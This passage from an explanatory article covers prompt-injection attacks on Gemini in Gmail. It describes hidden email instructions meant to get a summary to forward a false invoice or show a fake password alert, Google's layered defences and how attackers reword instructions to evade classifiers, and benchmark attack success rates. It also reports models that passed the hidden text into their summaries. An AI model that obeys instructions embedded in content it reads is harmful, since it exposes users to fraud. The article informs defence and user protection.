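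The instruction was meant for an assistant with permission to send email and would not work on one that only writes summaries. An invoice forwarded from the financial controller's account might look more trustworthy to whoever pays the bills. Sublime tested the email on several models. Some left the hidden text out of their summaries, some included it, and others flagged the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent does not report that any of them forwarded the invoice.

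## How has Google responded, and how well do its defences work?

Google usually responds to a particular scam by closing the loophole behind it. Hidden instructions to Gemini are a more general problem, and Google has built several defences against them that act at different stages of an attack. Outside tests suggest that newer Gemini models resist these instructions better than older ones, but Google has published little that shows how often attacks in Gmail succeed today.

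### From the Latta call to the "entirely false" statement

After the fake support call to Zach Latta in January 2025, Google suspended the Workspace account behind the scam. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a spokesperson said Google had no evidence of a "wide-scale tactic" but was strengthening its defences against people misusing g.co at sign-up. These measures addressed the email from a genuine Google domain, but not the login prompt that the caller wanted Latta to tap.

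Google gave a similar answer that April. Nick Johnson, the lead developer of the Ethereum Name Service, had described a phishing attack that used a specially created site address and an extremely long app name. IT Brew's *Google restricts app-name parameters in response to ‘sophisticated’ phishing attack* (2025) quotes Google as saying it knew of the attacker and had "rolled out protections to shut down this avenue for abuse". In both cases, Google announced the fix after the target published the details.

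On 13 June 2025, Google described its defences against prompt injection. About four weeks later, 0din published its demonstration of a false password alert. Google replied that it had not yet seen active attacks of that kind, but didn't say whether the trick worked. Google had said in June that it was still rolling out the software meant to detect malicious instructions, so the researcher may have tested Gemini before that defence was fully in place.

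On 1 September 2025, in *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025), Google denied several claims in the news that it had issued a broad warning to all Gmail users about a major security issue. Google didn't name the outlets or explain which events they had confused.

Google's denial is also fairly narrow. It accepted that phishers are always looking for ways into inboxes, and it encouraged people to adopt passkeys. A story could therefore report a real phishing campaign accurately even if its headline wrongly presented the campaign as an official warning to every user, as the New York Post's headline did in January.

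### Where each defence interrupts an attack

A hidden instruction can do harm only if it reaches Gemini, Gemini follows it, and the result reaches the user or the attacker. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes defences at each step.

Google's first defence is a set of separate machine-learning models, called content classifiers, trained to recognise malicious instructions in emails and files. The training examples draw on attacks that outside researchers reported through Google's reward programme. When someone asks Gemini about their mail, the classifiers can block the whole response, remove the unsafe part or let everything through. Gemini can't follow an instruction that the classifiers detect, but an attacker can keep rewording it to avoid detection.

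Google also surrounds the email with reminders for Gemini to do what the user asked and ignore any orders in its text, in case the classifiers miss malicious instructions. Gemini receives the reminders and the attack in the same stream of text, so the reminders work only if it gives them priority.

Google also trains Gemini to put the user's request ahead of hidden instructions, a method it calls "model hardening". Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, used automated red teaming, in which software generates attacks, to create realistic scenarios with hidden instructions aimed at sensitive information. It then trained Gemini to answer the user's original request in them.

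If Gemini obeys an attacker's instruction anyway, Google can still limit the damage. For example, an attacker might have an assistant put private information into the web address of an image. When the app loads the image, it sends that information to the attacker's server. Gemini doesn't load external images, and Google says this makes it immune to the image trick in EchoLeak, the flaw found in Copilot. Gemini also checks links with Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces suspicious ones with "suspicious link removed". A phishing site that is too new for Safe Browsing to recognise could still get through.

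Gemini also asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting calendar events. This could stop an instruction to forward a false invoice, like the one Sublime Security found, but only if forwarding needs confirmation and the user reads the request before agreeing to it.

Finally, Gemini can notify the user that it has blocked something and link to an explanation. The attack has failed by then, but the notice may make the user more careful with the rest of the email.

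Several of these defences would have done nothing against the 0din demonstration, because the false alert used a phone number rather than a link, and adding a sentence to a summary doesn't require confirmation. Only the classifiers, the reminders and the model's training could have kept the alert out of the summary.

Google updates the defences as it learns of new attacks. Gavish says Google can change the rules on links and confirmations quickly, without retraining a model. For the classifiers, it generates variants of a new attack, trains on some and tests on others. It then simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with and without a given defence. This is a good way to measure what a defence adds, but Gavish gives no results. The only figure is a 75% increase in the generation of artificial attack data, which doesn't show how many attacks succeed.

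According to Google's current help page, when Gemini identifies something as possibly malicious, it warns the user that the content has security risks. It may then leave out the malicious content and answer from the rest, or use none of the content. If someone asks for a summary of several emails and one is malicious, Gemini may not answer at all. Gemini gives no warning about an attack it fails to identify, so a summary without a warning doesn't prove that an email is safe.

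### How often do attacks on Gemini succeed?

Google DeepMind says that model hardening significantly lowered the success rate of attacks with little effect on Gemini's normal work. It evaluates Gemini with adaptive attacks, which are a much harder test than a fixed list of known attacks because the attacker changes the instruction in response to what the model does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent adaptive attacks easily bypassed defences for which the reported attack success rate had been 0%.

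Google claimed that Gemini 3 was more resistant to attacks but gave no figure, according to VentureBeat, which compared what four AI companies had disclosed by late spring 2026. The most useful figures on recent models therefore come from outsiders.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. To succeed, an attack generally had to cause the harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the assistant's answer.

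Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 8.5% of attempts succeeding, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, which did best. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, but nobody from Google did. Who wrote the paper probably had little effect on the ranking, because the participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

Unlike a scammer emailing a stranger, attackers in the competition could also see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn with the assistant.

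The team later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks and included a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is slightly biased against Gemini 2.5 Pro, because some of the attacks were included for having worked on it. But the team took at most nine attacks per model from each of 41 scenarios, so no more than 369 were included for that reason. That is too few to explain the gap, so the improvement looks real. Because every attack in the collection had already succeeded at least once, neither percentage is the chance that a new attack would work.

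Attacks on a still newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 29.6% of the time overall in *LivePI* (2026), a test of AI agents published in May. That was the highest rate among the five models tested. Email was one of the less effective routes. Depending on the model, 2% to 20% of email attacks succeeded, while instructions in group chats worked every time on all five. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* (2026), which lists the email results separately, gives a rate of 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or six successes in 50 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. The attacks and the set-up differed from those in the competition, so the results don't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro is more vulnerable to attack than its predecessors.

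An attacker who can keep trying has much better odds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security company that also ran the competition. A single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, but the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%, though it's unclear from the article which model reached that figure. A scammer can also send many emails, but usually can't see how the victim's assistant responds, which makes it harder to improve the next attempt.

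Other companies' results show that much lower rates are possible. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a benchmark in which attackers with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5. Their chance against the most resistant model from another company was 16.5%. The quoted results include no figure for Gemini.

None of these tests attacked Gemini inside Gmail, where Google's other defences also apply. Such defences can greatly reduce successful attacks. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser on 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's extra safeguards and on 0.5% with them. Google has also released newer models since the *LivePI* test. For both reasons, 12% is probably too high for Gmail today, but only Google's own before-and-after tests could show by how much.

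### What does "99.9%" mean?

Google's best-known security figure is about ordinary email filtering and doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection. In June 2025, Google said that Gmail automatically blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts and malware. In its September statement, it gave the same percentage for phishing and malware alone. The second claim is stronger because spam is probably far more common than phishing or malware, so a figure that includes it mostly reflects how well Gmail catches spam.

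Even a filter this good can miss a lot of messages. If Gmail blocks 10 million unwanted messages a minute, and these are exactly 99.9% of all those sent to its users, then about 10,000 a minute get through, or 14.4 million a day. Spread evenly over 2.5 billion users, that would be one message per person about every six months.

This assumes that the 10 million is a steady average and covers the same kinds of message as the percentage. It also assumes that Google can count what it misses, which is difficult because many people delete a bad email without reporting it. Google says "more than" 99.9%, so the number of messages getting through could be much lower. At 99.99%, it would be about 1.4 million a day.

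If the percentage includes spam, most of the missed messages could be unwanted advertising rather than phishing. But a high overall rate could also hide poor detection of phishing. If phishing made up 1% of the total and Gmail missed 5% of it, about 5,000 phishing emails a minute would get through, and the overall rate could still be 99.9%. The September claim makes this less likely because it excludes spam, but Google doesn't explain how it measured either figure.

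The messages that get through are also unlikely to be typical. An email that thousands of people receive is easier to detect than one written for a single person, and the German university's commercial filter missed almost all of the simulated phishing emails. The percentage doesn't cover phone calls.

### What can users do?

No single setting stops all the attacks that Gmail users face. The main options protect against different things:

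| Protection | What it helps stop | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Using a passkey | A fake login page that collects a password or code | The user approves a malicious app or someone else's device |
| Using a login code or prompt | A thief who has only the password | A caller persuades the user to read out the code or approve the prompt |
| Refusing any login, recovery or device request you didn't start | Fake support calls and device-code phishing | Malware steals a session that is already open |
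| Opening your account settings yourself to check an alert | False warnings in emails and AI summaries | An attack succeeds without any action by the user |
| Calling a known number before changing payment details | False invoices | The supplier's own phone line or staff are compromised |
| Turning off Gemini in Gmail | Hidden instructions aimed at Gemini's summaries | Ordinary phishing emails and calls continue |

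Passkeys are the best of these defences against fake login pages. Google has made them available to all Workspace customers, according to Neowin's *Google is making it harder for hackers to hijack your Workspace account*, so many people can use one at work as well as on a personal account. But if the account still accepts a password and code, a scammer can ask for those instead.

A passkey also doesn't protect a session after login. Some malware copies the session cookie from the victim's computer, and TechRadar's *Google Workspace is hitting back against the most prolific methods* cites an 84% increase in such data-stealing malware delivered by email in 2024. For Workspace, Google has introduced device-bound session credentials, which tie a session to the device where it started, so a stolen cookie shouldn't work on another computer.

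Some scammers don't need access to a victim's account. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* describes criminals who pose as police, send official-looking calendar invitations and use video calls to demand "legal fees". A more secure login can't stop a frightened person from paying. It is safer to end the call and contact the police on a number found independently.

Turning off Gmail's smart features keeps Gemini from summarising email, so a hidden instruction has no summary to change. How much someone loses depends on how much they use these features, which include older ones such as sorting mail into tabs. Hawkins (2026), in *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*, complains that people who want Gemini in Docs and Sheets have to accept it in Gmail too.

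Privacy may be a stronger reason to turn the features off. Google says Gemini doesn't learn directly from people's inboxes, but Hively (2026) argues in *Gemini could be poking through your emails* that connecting Gmail to Google Search still raises privacy concerns. If scams are the only concern, someone who finds the summaries useful can reasonably keep them, as long as they open the original email and check any urgent request independently before acting on it.
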